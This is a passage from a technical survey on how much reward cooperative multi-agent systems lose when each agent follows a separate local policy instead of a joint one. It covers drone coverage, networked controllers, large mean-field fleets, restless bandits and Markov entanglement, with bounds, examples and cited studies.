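Agrawal and colleagues show that their constant is the best possible for random sets, but their example doesn't rule out a better one for drones. In their example, the value is 1 if the set contains anything, and each of n items is in it with probability 1/n. This corresponds to n drones taking turns covering one cell. Independent drones that use the same probabilities leave the cell empty about 37% of the time, but they could instead agree that drone 1 always covers it.

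This kind of agreement is impossible in a harder example, where 100 drones have to cover 100 cells and wind leaves each drone within reach of 10 cells picked at random. If the drones pool their information, they can cover all 100 cells in more than 99% of episodes. Without pooling, no drone can be permanently assigned to a cell, because it can reach that cell only a tenth of the time. With one drone per cell on average, the most reliable plan would have ten drones go to each cell whenever they can reach it, which covers the cell with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%. Separate policies therefore cover at most about 65 cells on average, compared with the roughly 63.4 that the bound guarantees for 100 drones. As the number of drones and cells grows and each drone can reach a smaller share of the cells, both figures, as fractions of the total, approach 1 − 1/e.

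No algorithm that returns separate policies can guarantee more than 63% of the joint optimum, however long it runs. Chen and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "decomposability does not inherently limit approximation quality", but this is right only about the factor of one half.

### When an extra drone can do harm

The bound requires a monotone reward, meaning that adding a drone never lowers it. Suppose a quiet drone earns 1 for filming an animal, but only if a noisy drone isn't there to scare it away. Returns still diminish, but the reward is not monotone. A joint policy that sends the quiet drone to the site 1% of the time and the noisy one the other 99%, never both, earns 0.01 on average. If each drone keeps the same frequency but acts independently, the average falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, because the noisy drone is absent only 1% of the time. Reducing the quiet drone's share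 of the time brings the ratio of the two rewards as close to zero as one likes. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* shows this with a two-item example.

This breaks the copying argument but doesn't prove that separate policies are bad, because the noisy drone could stay away. Copying still works reasonably well when no drone is too predictable. *On Submodular Prophet Inequalities and Correlation Gap* (2021) proves that the independent version keeps at least (1 − p)(1 − 1/e) of the value if no item has a probability above p. For drones, p is the highest probability, under the joint optimum, that any given drone is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. If p is 0.5, the copies keep at least 31.6% of the value.

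### When an object counts only once per episode

In Chen and colleagues' model, returns diminish across drones but not over time, so a drone that observes the same ten objects for 20 steps earns as much as one that observes ten new objects at each step. For mapping or search, counting each object once per episode would make more sense.

Planning then becomes much harder, even for one drone. A drone that the wind pushes around has to remember where it has been as well as know where it is. *Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (Rohwedder and Zenklusen, 2026) gives the best general guarantee so far for a single agent. Its policy earns at least a fraction of order 1/log H of the optimum, and each decision uses only about log H points from the agent's past. Computing the policy takes more than polynomial time. The previous best fraction, from *Planning with Submodular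 Objective Functions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), was of order 1/H.

Zolfimoselo and colleagues get a constant factor for whole teams by assuming that old visits stop mattering. In their example, drones monitor traffic on a grid of roads. Looking at a road uses up its value, which then recovers, reaching a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its maximum after ℓ steps. Each drone remembers its own last m locations as well as its current one. Their algorithm plans for the drones in sequence, as Chen and colleagues' does, and up to sampling error it earns at least

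(1 − c)/(2 − c)

of the joint optimum, where c measures how much visits from before the remembered window can still reduce the value of a new one. For the traffic example, c = e^(−β(m+1)). With β = 0.4, a drone with no memory keeps at least 25%, and one that remembers three earlier locations keeps at least 44%. The memory is expensive: with ten locations, each drone's table grows from 10 entries per step to 10,000. If rewards simply add up over time, c is zero and the factor goes back to one half.

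Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 time steps and random starting positions. They compared its separate policies with policy-gradient learners whose rules are action-factored because they use the whole team's locations. With equal computing time, the two performed about equally well for up to six drones, and the separate policies did better from ten drones on. With 20 times as much computing time, the policy-gradient learners got up to 6% more reward than the separate policies for teams of up to 15 drones, but less with 30.

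The 6% shows that at this scale the advantage of pooled information was small enough that the difficulty of learning cancelled it. It does not measure the policy-class loss, because neither side found its best policies.

### Certifying a particular plan

A worst-case factor of one half is a poor guide to how good a given plan is. Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar (2017), in *Decentralized Planning in Stochastic Environments with Submodular Rewards*, found a way to assess a plan more precisely once planning is finished. Their planner is nearly the same as the later one from Chen and colleagues, with the main difference that in each round it plans for every remaining agent and adds the one that contributes most. They prove that a team's value is itself a monotone submodular function of the set of policies in it, so a classic result on greedy selection guarantees at least half the value of the best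 decomposable policy.

That is a weaker benchmark than the joint optimum. But the two-team proof works for any order of agents, so it also applies to Kumar and colleagues' planner and shows that the planner keeps at least half the joint optimum.

To check a finished plan, they compute for each agent i how much the team would gain from one extra copy of that agent, flying the best policy available to it. Call this gain δᵢ. No set of separate policies can then be worth more than

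V + δ₁ + … + δₙ.

If extra copies would add little, the plan must be close to optimal. In simulated security games with 10 to 60 agents guarding 10 to 20 targets on a rail network, this test guaranteed that some plans achieved close to 90% of the optimum. For sensors tracking moving targets, the guarantees ranged from 57% to 76%.

In the security games, the same check also bounds the policy-class loss. A separate policy can copy each drone in the best joint policy, so adding those drones to the finished team can raise its value by at most the sum of the δᵢ. The joint optimum is therefore below the same ceiling. Where the certificate is 90%, separate policies lose at most 10% of the joint optimum, compared with the 37% the general bound allows.

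### When the drones get in each other's way

All these guarantees require that drones not affect each other's movements. If drone 2's turbulence can push drone 1 off course, drone 1's next location depends on more than its own state and action, and a separate policy may be unable to reproduce drone 1's behavior under the joint optimum. The starting positions must also be fixed or independent, because otherwise each drone's location carries information about the others' from the start.

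Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, allow some interference between agents. They call a problem δ-dependent if changing what the other agents do never shifts the probabilities of an agent's next state by more than δ in total. (This δ is not the failure probability in Theorem 1.) Their algorithm replaces the real movements with an approximation in which the agents are independent. It then improves one agent's policy at a time until no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

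For average reward per step, the result is at least about half the value of the best decomposable policy, minus an error proportional to nδ. The error also depends on how slowly the effect of the system's starting point fades. So the guarantee disappears as the team grows unless each pair of drones interferes less.

The test problems were small enough to compute the joint optimum exactly, which makes the results unusually informative. In one set of tests, robots on a grid try to reach targets, and a robot's move is less likely to succeed if it would have to share the destination square.

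| Robots | Grid | Targets | Separate policies | Joint optimum | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.312 | 0.333 | 93.7% |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.460 | 0.504 | 91.3% |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | 1 | 0.318 | 0.334 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 10 × 10 | 2 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 100% |

Across all nine robot problems, the separate policies kept between 91% and 100% of the joint optimum. In seven patrolling problems, with two or three units trying to catch one or two adversaries, they kept at least 99.8%. The policy-class loss can't be larger than the total shortfall, so it was at most 9% in every case. Finding the separate policies was also faster in all but the smallest problems. For three robots on the 4 by 4 grid, it took 42 seconds, compared with 446 seconds for the joint optimum.

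The largest of these teams had four robots. For larger teams, computing the joint optimum for comparison soon becomes impossible. The nδ in the error term is based on the worst case, in which every agent can disturb every other.

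## Networks in which each agent depends mainly on its neighbours

When any agent can disturb any other, the error in Sahabandu and colleagues' guarantee grows with the size of the team. But a traffic signal directly affects only the signals next to it, however large the city is. Researchers have used this locality to show that an agent can estimate its value accurately from its own neighbourhood. The guarantees that it can also act well on local information are weaker.

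### How influence fades with distance

The n agents are the nodes of a graph, and two agents are neighbors if an edge joins them. If the agents are traffic signals, the local state sᵢ of signal i might be the length of its queue, and its action aᵢ the direction that gets a green light. Each agent's next state depends on its own current state and action and on its neighbors' current states. Each agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on its own state and action, and the team earns the sum.

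The process has no last step, so value is commonly measured as either the discounted total reward or the average reward per step. The discounted total multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, for some γ below 1.

Fix a decomposable policy, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be agent i's expected future reward if the team starts in joint state s, takes joint action a and then follows the policy. (With average rewards, Qᵢ adds up how far agent i's rewards are above or below their long-run average.) The exponential decay property holds if there are constants c and ρ < 1 such that, for every decomposable policy and every agent i,

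|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s̃, ã)| ≤ c ρᵈ⁺¹

whenever (s, a) and (s̃, ã) differ only for agents more than d hops from i.

Discounting alone guarantees this property, as Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) point out in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. A disturbance travels one hop per step, so one that starts more than d hops away takes at least d + 1 steps to reach agent i and can change that agent's discounted rewards by at most γᵈ⁺¹/(1 − γ) in total. The property therefore holds with ρ = γ and c = 1/(1 − γ), however strongly neighbors affect each other. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, use the same argument for policies that also depend on the neighbors' states.

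With average rewards, late effects count in full, so the influence itself has to fade. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, give a sufficient condition. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in agent j's state can shift the probabilities of agent i's next state, measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For Cᵢᵢ, agent i's own action may change too. If

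Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1 for every agent i,

then the property holds with c = 1/(1 − ρ), because each step shrinks the largest disturbance by at least a factor of ρ.

This condition is hard to meet. If a traffic signal can clear five cars per step and at most five arrive, a queue of twenty and an empty queue lead to next states that don't overlap, so Cᵢᵢ = 1 and the condition fails. The property may still hold, and Qu, Lin and colleagues found that it did in many randomly generated problems.

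### What a short radius saves

A truncated value function leaves out everything more than d hops away. Suppose each signal has four states and two actions, and ρ = ½. Then c = 2 and the error is at most 0.5ᵈ. The table has 8ᵐ entries, where m is the number of signals within d hops.

| Hops (d) | Largest error | Entries, signals along one road | Entries, signals on a grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
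| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 32,768 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2.1 million | 3.8 × 10²² |

A table covering 100 signals would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. Along a road, three hops reduce the error to a sixteenth of c with a table that fits on any computer. On a grid, three hops cover 25 signals, and the table is too large to store. Slower decay also makes the table too large. With ρ = 0.9, reducing the error to a sixteenth of c takes 26 hops, and even along a road the table would have about 7 × 10⁴⁷ entries.

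The agents need these tables only during training. A finished policy that reads only its own state has eight entries per signal.

### Why accurate values are not enough

The decay property concerns how well agents can evaluate a given policy. It doesn't show that the best local policy is close to the joint optimum, since the property can hold even in a network of two agents where that policy falls well short.

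At every step, agent 1's state is drawn afresh from M equally likely symbols. Agent 2 sees only its own state, which is "right" or "wrong", and earns 1 for each step in which it is "right". With probability 0.4, agent 2's next state is "right" if its action names agent 1's current symbol and "wrong" if it doesn't. With probability 0.6, a coin toss decides the next state. The coefficients for agent 2 add up to 0.8, so the decay property holds. Truncating at one hop causes no error, since no agent is further away.

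Agent 2 would earn 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 per step if it knew the symbol, but earns 0.3 + 0.4/M without that knowledge. For large M, the policy-class loss is close to 0.4, or 57% of the joint optimum.

Here, reading one neighbour's state would eliminate the loss from independent execution. In a larger network, we need to compare policies directly to find out how quickly the loss falls as each agent reads the states of more distant agents.

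### Controllers that read nearby states

Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems*, make this comparison for problems in which states and actions are real numbers. Each agent's next state is a weighted sum of the states and actions in its neighborhood, and the team minimizes a quadratic cost. One of their examples is a building whose zones exchange heat. The best centralized rule sets agent i's action to

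uᵢ = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is agent j's state and the gain Kᵢⱼ determines how strongly agent i reacts to it. The local version keeps the gains for agents within d hops and sets the rest to zero.

Shin and colleagues prove that the gains shrink exponentially with distance, and that for all d above some threshold, the local rule costs at most Γδᵈ‖x(0)‖² more than the centralized one, with δ < 1. They assume the following:

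- The weights in the dynamics and the cost are bounded, and every action costs something.
- Some linear rule can bring the system to rest, and the cost reflects any deviation that would not die out by itself.
- The number of agents at distance d grows more slowly than exponentially. Grids satisfy this, but a family of ever-larger branching trees does not.

If the constants in these assumptions don't depend on the number of agents, neither do Γ and δ.

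A centralized controller can react immediately to a cold zone at the far end of the building, before any of the cold arrives, but the best reaction is very small. The time disturbances take to travel is therefore not the reason the gains shrink.

The theorem's explicit constants are too pessimistic to help anyone choose d. If the bound on the weights is 2 and the other constants in the assumptions are ½, the formula for the decay rate of the gains gives a number within 10⁻⁵⁰ of 1. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be conservative, and a small example suggests by how much. Take twelve zones in a ring, where xᵢ is a zone's deviation from its target temperature and

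xᵢ(t + 1) = 0.6 xᵢ(t) + 0.2 [xᵢ₋₁(t) + xᵢ₊₁(t)] + uᵢ(t),

and let the cost be the sum of all the squared deviations and actions. Solving for the centralized rule gives a gain of 0.343 for a zone's own temperature, 0.129 for each adjacent zone, 0.008 for zones two away and 0.0007 for zones three away. If the starting deviations are independent and equally variable, keeping only the first gain raises the expected cost by 8.3%. Keeping the first two raises it by 0.03%.

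In this example, a decomposable policy loses at most 8.3%, and reading the adjacent zones removes nearly all of that loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee a similar result for d = 0 in general, since zero may be below the threshold. *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure* (2022) covers networks in which direct effects can reach beyond the neighbors, as long as they fade exponentially with distance.

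### Moving agents with limited vision

Robots and vehicles move, so their neighbours change. In *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, DeWeese and Qu (2024) study agents that each move independently, by at most one unit of distance per step. Two agents affect each other's reward only within distance R, and they see each other within a larger distance v. Agents that see each other, directly or through a chain of other agents, pool their states and choose their actions jointly. These "group decentralized" policies, described in the first section, include every policy in which each agent reads only its own current state, and many others.

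Two agents in different groups are more than v apart and can close the gap by at most 2 per step. They therefore can't affect each other's reward for the next

k = ⌊(v − R)/2⌋

steps. A group that ignores everyone out of view loses nothing over those steps, and later rewards are discounted by at least γᵏ⁺¹. If r_max is the largest size of the team's reward in one step, the best group policy falls short of the joint optimum by at most

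2γᵏ⁺¹ r_max/(1 − γ).

DeWeese and Qu also construct a problem in which every such policy loses at least ½γᵏ⁺² r_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the two bounds differ by a factor of 4.4, so the upper bound can't be improved much in general. DeWeese and Qu summarize the loss as of order γᵛ, but both bounds shrink only as fast as γ^(v/2), since the agents may be approaching each other. With γ = 0.9, the agents have to see 86 units beyond R to bring the upper bound down to 1% of the largest possible loss.

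The upper bound doesn't cover decomposable policies, which can't use information held by other agents in view. Storage still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. In one simulation with eight agents, no group had more than three members, so DeWeese and Qu only had to compute a policy for three agents.

In another simulation, two agents start 24 and 25 steps from a target, on opposite sides. Reaching it earns 100, each agent receives a penalty of 500 if they come within 20 steps of each other, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The joint optimum is 8.85, reached when the closer agent goes first. A group policy that plans as if no other agents existed outside its view earned 6.74 with a vision range of 25, 8.26 with 35 and 8.85 with 45. For a range of 25, the upper bound on the loss is more than 14,000 because it scales with the collision penalty.

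The agents could avoid even the loss of 2.11 at a range of 25 if they knew where they started. Their moves are deterministic, so the farther agent could wait a fixed number of steps without observing anything. The group policies lose reward because they have no memory and must work from every starting position.

DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, give each agent memory. Each agent estimates the current positions of the agents it has seen, shares these estimates with its group and plans as if they were correct. The table compares this method with the better of two memoryless policies.

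| Task | Vision range | Without memory | With memory | Joint optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take turns at a target | 25 | 6.74 | 6.74 | 8.85 |
| Take turns at a target | 20.5 | −1,088 | −202 | 8.85 |
| Split up for rewards, then rejoin | 2 | 400 | 464 | 464 |
| Find a route around an unseen obstacle | 5 | 0 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Settle on separate squares | 1 | 2,000 | 2,328 | 2,405 |

In the last task, one agent already occupies the best square. A second agent without memory heads for the same square, sees the first agent, turns back, forgets what it saw and repeats this forever. An agent with memory avoids this loop. In the obstacle task, the agent with memory still loses 4% because it sets off in the wrong direction before it sees the obstacle.

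If all the agents start in view of each other and their moves are deterministic, the estimates are always right, and with enough computation the policy reaches the joint optimum. Memory doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee. For γ = 0.9 and rewards of the same size, the general bound for policies with memory is more than 50 times looser than the one above.

### Learning from local information

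All the bounds so far concern policies already computed. Zhang and colleagues, whose two-by-two game came up earlier, instead study what agents on a fixed network can learn when each chooses actions based on its own state and uses values truncated at d hops.

In the hidden-state example from the first section, the gradient is zero when the agent chooses ℓ and r equally often. The state moves one place left along the line L, M, R after ℓ and one place right after r, except that it stays put at the ends, where the team earns 1. If the agent chooses ℓ with probability p, and x = p(1 − p), the average reward is

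J(p) = 1 − x/(1 − x).

At p = ½, choosing ℓ is worth 1/3 more than average when the state is L and 1/3 less when it is R. The agent can't tell these states apart, so the two effects cancel and the gradient is zero. Knowing the exact value of every state would not change this. The agent could still gain nearly 1/3 by changing only its own policy, so a zero gradient doesn't guarantee even that each agent is doing its best given what the others do. Zhang and colleagues construct a second version to confirm that the problem persists when agents affect each other only through neighboring states.

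What they can guarantee is that learning approaches a point with a small gradient. Their algorithm estimates values and improves the policies at the same time, and after T steps the smallest expected squared gradient so far is of order

T^(−(1 − b)) + ε² + ρ^(2(d + 1)),

where b is a step-size setting between ¾ and 1. The first term shrinks slowly: making it ten times smaller takes more than 10,000 times as many steps. The other two terms don't shrink with more data. The last comes from truncation, and ε is the error from compressing each agent's value table into a fixed number of features. A larger d reduces the truncation error but can increase ε, because the same features have to describe more agents.

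Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off on 8 to 64 machines arranged in lines or grids. Each machine has four local states and two actions, as in the traffic example. On lines with 16 features, the average reward per machine was 0.676 at d = 1 but only 0.392 at d = 3. On grids, d = 2 and d = 3 needed 64 features to match d = 1. Full tables did worse, reaching at most 0.369 on lines and about 0.058 on grids, which is unsurprising given that training lasted 3,000 steps and a one-hop table on a grid already has up to 32,768 entries. The experiment doesn't include the joint optimum, so it doesn't measure the policy-class loss.

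### What an entropy bonus costs

Zhang and colleagues address this with the entropy bonus described earlier. If the bonus is large enough, the changed objective has a single peak. The expected gap between the final policy and that peak then shrinks at a rate of about log T/√T, down to a floor set by the truncation and feature errors. The proof also assumes that no action's probability falls below a fixed minimum.

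In the two-by-two game, the team earned 1.66 instead of 2 with the bonus, and the bonus does more harm in the hidden-state example. Adding λ times the entropy of the agent's choice to J(p) gives an objective with two equally good peaks when λ is below 8/9. At 8/9 the peaks merge at p = ½, which is the worst policy under the original reward. The convergence theorem requires λ to be larger than 8/9, so whenever it applies, the agent learns to earn 2/3 instead of approaching 1. Removing the bonus after training doesn't reliably fix this, because the gradient at p = ½ is zero and the agent needs some noise to move away from that point.

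The bound in Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, relies on an even larger entropy bonus. The paper compares policies directly on a fixed network and proves that when each agent reads the states within d hops, the best such policy comes within order (d + 1)^(−μ) of the best action-factored policy. The proof requires γ < 0.8, coefficients Cᵢⱼ that add up to less than ½ for each agent, and a minimum entropy weight.

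With γ = ½ and two actions per agent, that minimum weight is about 109 times the largest reward. At exactly that weight, μ is zero, so the bound doesn't shrink as d grows. The bonus dominates the objective so much that the optimal policy chooses every action with a probability between 49.5% and 50.5%. Information is therefore nearly worthless to these agents, whether it comes from nearby or far away. Zhang, Qu and colleagues report that their algorithm also performs well in simulations outside the theorem's conditions.

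Zhang and colleagues describe a newer result by Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2026), who prove that good cooperative policies exist for discounted problems on graphs when influence decays with distance. Under those policies, agents can read their neighbors' states and coordinate their actions. Computing the policies efficiently for many agents is still an open problem.

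## Large fleets with weak links between agents

Unlike a traffic signal, which can respond mainly to nearby signals, a ride-hailing vehicle has to account for the whole fleet, because any other vehicle may take the order it was waiting for. But as the fleet grows, each vehicle affects the others less and the fleet as a whole becomes easier to predict, so a vehicle can do nearly as well with a forecast of the fleet's behavior as with live information about it.

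### How an average becomes predictable

Suppose each of n vehicles is free with probability ½, independently of the others. One vehicle changes the fraction of free vehicles by 1/n. The fraction typically differs from ½ by about 1/(2√n), which is 25 percentage points for four vehicles, 5 for 100 and 0.5 for 10,000.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the reward. In the selection task, 100 independent agents pick exactly the 50 highest numbers 8% of the time, and 10,000 agents pick exactly the 5,000 highest 0.8% of the time. But if each agent acts when its number is above ½, on average only about 4 of 100 agents choose wrongly, and about 40 of 10,000. If the team loses 1/n for each agent that chooses wrongly, the policy-class loss is at most 4% for 100 agents and 0.4% for 10,000.

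### A rule built on a forecast

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem about n identical agents. Each agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on two distributions: μ, the fraction of agents in each state, and ν, the fraction taking each action. The team's reward is the average over the agents. The local policy works as follows:

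1. Find the best rule for an infinitely large team. This rule, π(s, μ), takes in an agent's own state and the current distribution.
2. Tell every agent the starting distribution. In an infinite team chance averages out, so each agent can calculate what the distribution will be at every later step.
3. At each step, the agent applies π to its own state and the calculated distribution, and never looks at the real one.

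The resulting rule is decomposable because it depends only on the agent's own state and the time step. All agents share it, so storing it takes |S| |A| numbers per time step, regardless of team size. A rule that depends on the actual distribution of agents across states needs more storage. For 100 vehicles with four states each, there are 176,851 possible distributions, which is still far fewer than the 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ joint states.

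Mondal and colleagues prove that the local policy's value is within order

(√|S| + √|A|)/√n

of the best value agents can reach when they see the real distribution. If rewards and movements don't depend on what the other agents are doing, only on where they are, the √|A| drops out.

The proof compares the team of n agents with an infinite team. Any fixed rule earns nearly the same reward in both, with a difference of order 1/√n. The best rule for n agents therefore earns about as much in the infinite team, where π earns at least as much as that rule. The forecast is always right in the infinite team, so the local policy earns exactly what π does there, and nearly that much in the team of n agents.

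Errors in the forecast can grow, because a shift in the distribution changes how agents move, which shifts the distribution further. The proof lets errors grow by a factor of up to

S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1 + L_P)

per step, where L_P measures how strongly the distributions affect an agent's next state and L_Q how strongly they affect its choice of action. It requires γS_P < 1, so that discounting outweighs the growth. With γ = 0.9, this is a severe restriction. Even if the policy ignores the distribution, moving every other agent somewhere else may change the probabilities of an agent's next state by at most 5.6 percentage points. Some condition of this kind is necessary for the forecast to stay useful. If imbalances grow by 20% per step, a chance imbalance of half a point among 10,000 agents would reach 50 points in about 25 steps.

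The constants are also large. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten states, five actions, γ = ½, and sensitivities of 0.1 for the reward, the movements and the policy, the bound on the loss is about 91/√n, while the maximum possible return is 2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for fewer than about 2,000 agents, and reducing the bound to 1% of the maximum return requires about 21 million agents.

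The theorem's comparison covers only policies in which all the agents follow the same rule and respond smoothly to the distribution, so it is narrower than a comparison with the joint optimum. The shared rule can be a restriction, since two agents that share a rule succeed at most half the time in the permutation game, although Mondal and colleagues treat it as none. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) starts from agents that share all their information. In *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams*, Braun, Sanjari and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to fleets with a fixed number of agent types, such as cars and vans. They prove that as the fleet grows, policies in which each agent reads its own state and the current distribution of each type approach the best that any centralized policy can do, but the agents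 still need to see those distributions.

In Mondal and colleagues' experiment, firms decide whether to invest in the quality of their products, and improvement becomes harder as average quality rises. The researchers compared a learned rule given the real distribution with the same rule given the forecast. The difference shrank with more firms and grew with more quality levels. It measures what that rule gains from live information. Because nobody computed the joint optimum, this experiment also leaves the policy-class loss unmeasured.

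Agents don't need the forecast if the best plan keeps the fleet's distribution constant, because the forecast is then the same at every step and can be built into the rule. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) found that rules using only an agent's own state were enough in its test tasks, which have solutions of this kind.

### Restless bandits and index policies

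In a restless bandit, a controller can serve at most K of n machines per step. Each machine's state keeps changing even without service, with probabilities that depend only on that state and on whether the controller serves the machine, so only the limit K links the machines.

Whittle proposed a compact policy for this problem in 1988. He considered planning for one machine by itself, with a hypothetical fee for each service. The machine's index in a given state is the fee at which serving it stops being worthwhile. The controller serves the K machines with the highest indices. For identical machines with ten states, the policy is a list of ten numbers, however many machines there are.

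An index policy is not decomposable, since whether a machine gets service depends on the indices of all the others. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the policy is action-factored. The machines can still run it without the joint state if a dispatcher announces the K-th highest index at each step, because each machine can then compare its own index with that cutoff.

Fixing the cutoff in advance would make the policy decomposable, because each machine would request service whenever its index was above a set fee. Machines exactly at the fee would choose at random. If the limit only has to hold on average, the best such policy earns at least as much as the joint optimum under the strict limit, because any policy that meets the strict limit also meets the average one.

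Under the strict limit, independent machines need a safety margin. Suppose K is half the fleet and the team can tolerate exceeding it about once in 700 steps. A fleet of 10,000 machines can then average 4,850 requests per step instead of 5,000, a 3% loss of capacity, while a fleet of 100 can average only 36 instead of 50, a 28% loss. If the limit must never be exceeded and the machines' states are independent, no more than K machines can have any chance of requesting service at a given step, so they have to take turns on a fixed schedule.

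Most research on restless bandits and related problems keeps the central ranking, or something like it, and studies how far the policy is from the joint optimum. *Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (2025) reviews the results. For discounted rewards, Brown and Smith proved in 2020 that the gap per machine in a fleet of n machines shrinks at least as fast as n raised to the power log₂√γ. With γ = 0.9, halving that bound requires a fleet about 9,000 times as large. In 2023, Brown and Zhang improved the rate to 1/√n, even when every machine is different.

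Some policies do much better, with gaps of order 1/n or even exponentially small in n, if the problem is non-degenerate. Roughly, this means that the ideal plan serves some but not all of the machines at the cutoff, so the controller can absorb small fluctuations by serving a few more or fewer of them. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) proves exponential convergence in probability without this assumption, for problems with several limits at once. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) obtains a gap of order 1/n for average rewards. These gaps come from simplified planning, and acting independently would add to them.

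### Markov entanglement

Ride-hailing companies such as DiDi and Lyft have assigned orders using a sum of values learned separately for each driver. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) shows when such a sum is accurate.

Fix a policy, and let P be the matrix of probabilities of going from one combination of joint state and joint action to the next. For two agents, P is separable if

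P = x₁(A₁ ⊗ B₁) + … + xₘ(Aₘ ⊗ Bₘ).

Here each Aⱼ is a transition matrix for the first agent alone, each Bⱼ is one for the second, ⊗ means that the two move independently, and the weights xⱼ add up to 1. If the joint transition matrix can't be written this way, the agents are entangled. The term comes from quantum physics, where the definition has the same form except that the weights can't be negative.

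P is separable if and only if the marginal distribution of each agent's next state and action depends only on that agent's current state and action. The agents may still be correlated. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin to decide which of two drivers takes each order. Exactly one driver works at any time, but each works half the time whatever the other's state, so P is separable. The policy isn't even action-factored, though, because both drivers' actions depend on the same coin toss.

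Chen and Peng prove that if P is separable, the policy's value is exactly a sum of per-agent values, and each agent can learn its own part from its own observations. Conversely, if the value splits this way for every reward that is a sum of individual rewards, P must be separable.

When P isn't separable, they measure entanglement as its distance from the nearest separable matrix. One version of the distance looks at a single agent's next state and action. To see how this limits the error, suppose that whatever the other agents are doing, the probabilities of agent i's next state and action stay within ε, in total variation distance, of those it has learned from its own observations. If its rewards are between 0 and 1, no future value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so one wrong prediction changes its estimated value by at most γε/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted errors over all later steps gives at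 most

γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.005, the error is at most 0.45, when the value itself can be as high as 10.

In a large fleet under an index policy, ε is small in most situations that arise. A machine's chance of service depends on its own index and the cutoff, and the cutoff barely moves if the mix of states is steady. Under technical conditions, Chen and Peng prove that the entanglement per agent is of order 1/√n in a fleet of n agents, so the error of the summed values is of order √n for the whole fleet. With a constant of C, the total error is up to 10C for 100 agents and 100C for 10,000, while the error per agent falls from 0.1C to 0.01C.

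Chen and Peng also show how to estimate entanglement from data, so a company can check whether summing is reasonable for its own policy.

### An accurate value is not a good policy

The √n result holds for any index policy that meets the conditions, even a bad one. For example, a controller that gives priority to the machines that need service least follows an index policy, and summing per-agent values can accurately estimate its poor performance.

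A policy whose value is exactly a sum of per-agent values can also be worse than one whose value isn't. Suppose each of two drivers is permanently near the customers or far from them, and one order per step earns 1 if a near driver takes it and 0 otherwise. Choosing the driver by coin toss earns an average of ½ per step for each near driver, so its value is a sum of per-driver values. The best policy always sends a near driver when there is one. It earns 1 per step with either one or two near drivers, so its value can't be written as such a sum. With one near driver, the coin toss earns half as much on average as the best policy.

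Weber and Weiss proved in 1990 that, for restless bandits under certain conditions, the error per machine from using a service fee to split the optimal value goes to zero as the fleet grows. But Adelman and Mersereau showed in 2008 that the same method can be arbitrarily inaccurate for more general problems with weak links. Even an accurate split doesn't make the policy decomposable, because someone still has to compare the machines.

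### Shared shocks

Averaging removes only randomness that affects each agent separately. Suppose a concert is equally likely to be in the north or south of a city, and each vehicle independently gets a private tip that is right 60% of the time. The team's reward is the fraction of vehicles that go to the right side. A lone vehicle loses nothing by acting on its own tip. In a fleet of 100, vehicles that pool their tips and follow the majority would choose correctly nearly 98% of the time, while vehicles acting separately would still average 60%. The policy-class loss therefore rises from 0 for one vehicle to about 0.38 for 100, and approaches 0.4 as the fleet grows.

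Announcing the location publicly would remove this loss. If every agent sees a shared shock, they can all update their forecasts in the same way. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control* (2023) allows shared shocks in a model where the agents have complete information. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (2026) addresses the harder problem of controlling a common hidden state when each agent has only its own observations and past actions.

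### Rewards that hinge on one agent

A large fleet doesn't help if the reward depends on exactly which vehicle acts. In the selection task, 100 independent agents pick out the highest number only 37% of the time, and larger teams do no better. Mondal and colleagues' theorem gives no useful bound here. One agent's action changes the fractions in ν by only 1/n but can change the reward by 1, so the reward's sensitivity to ν has to grow in proportion to n, which makes the bound worse as the fleet grows.

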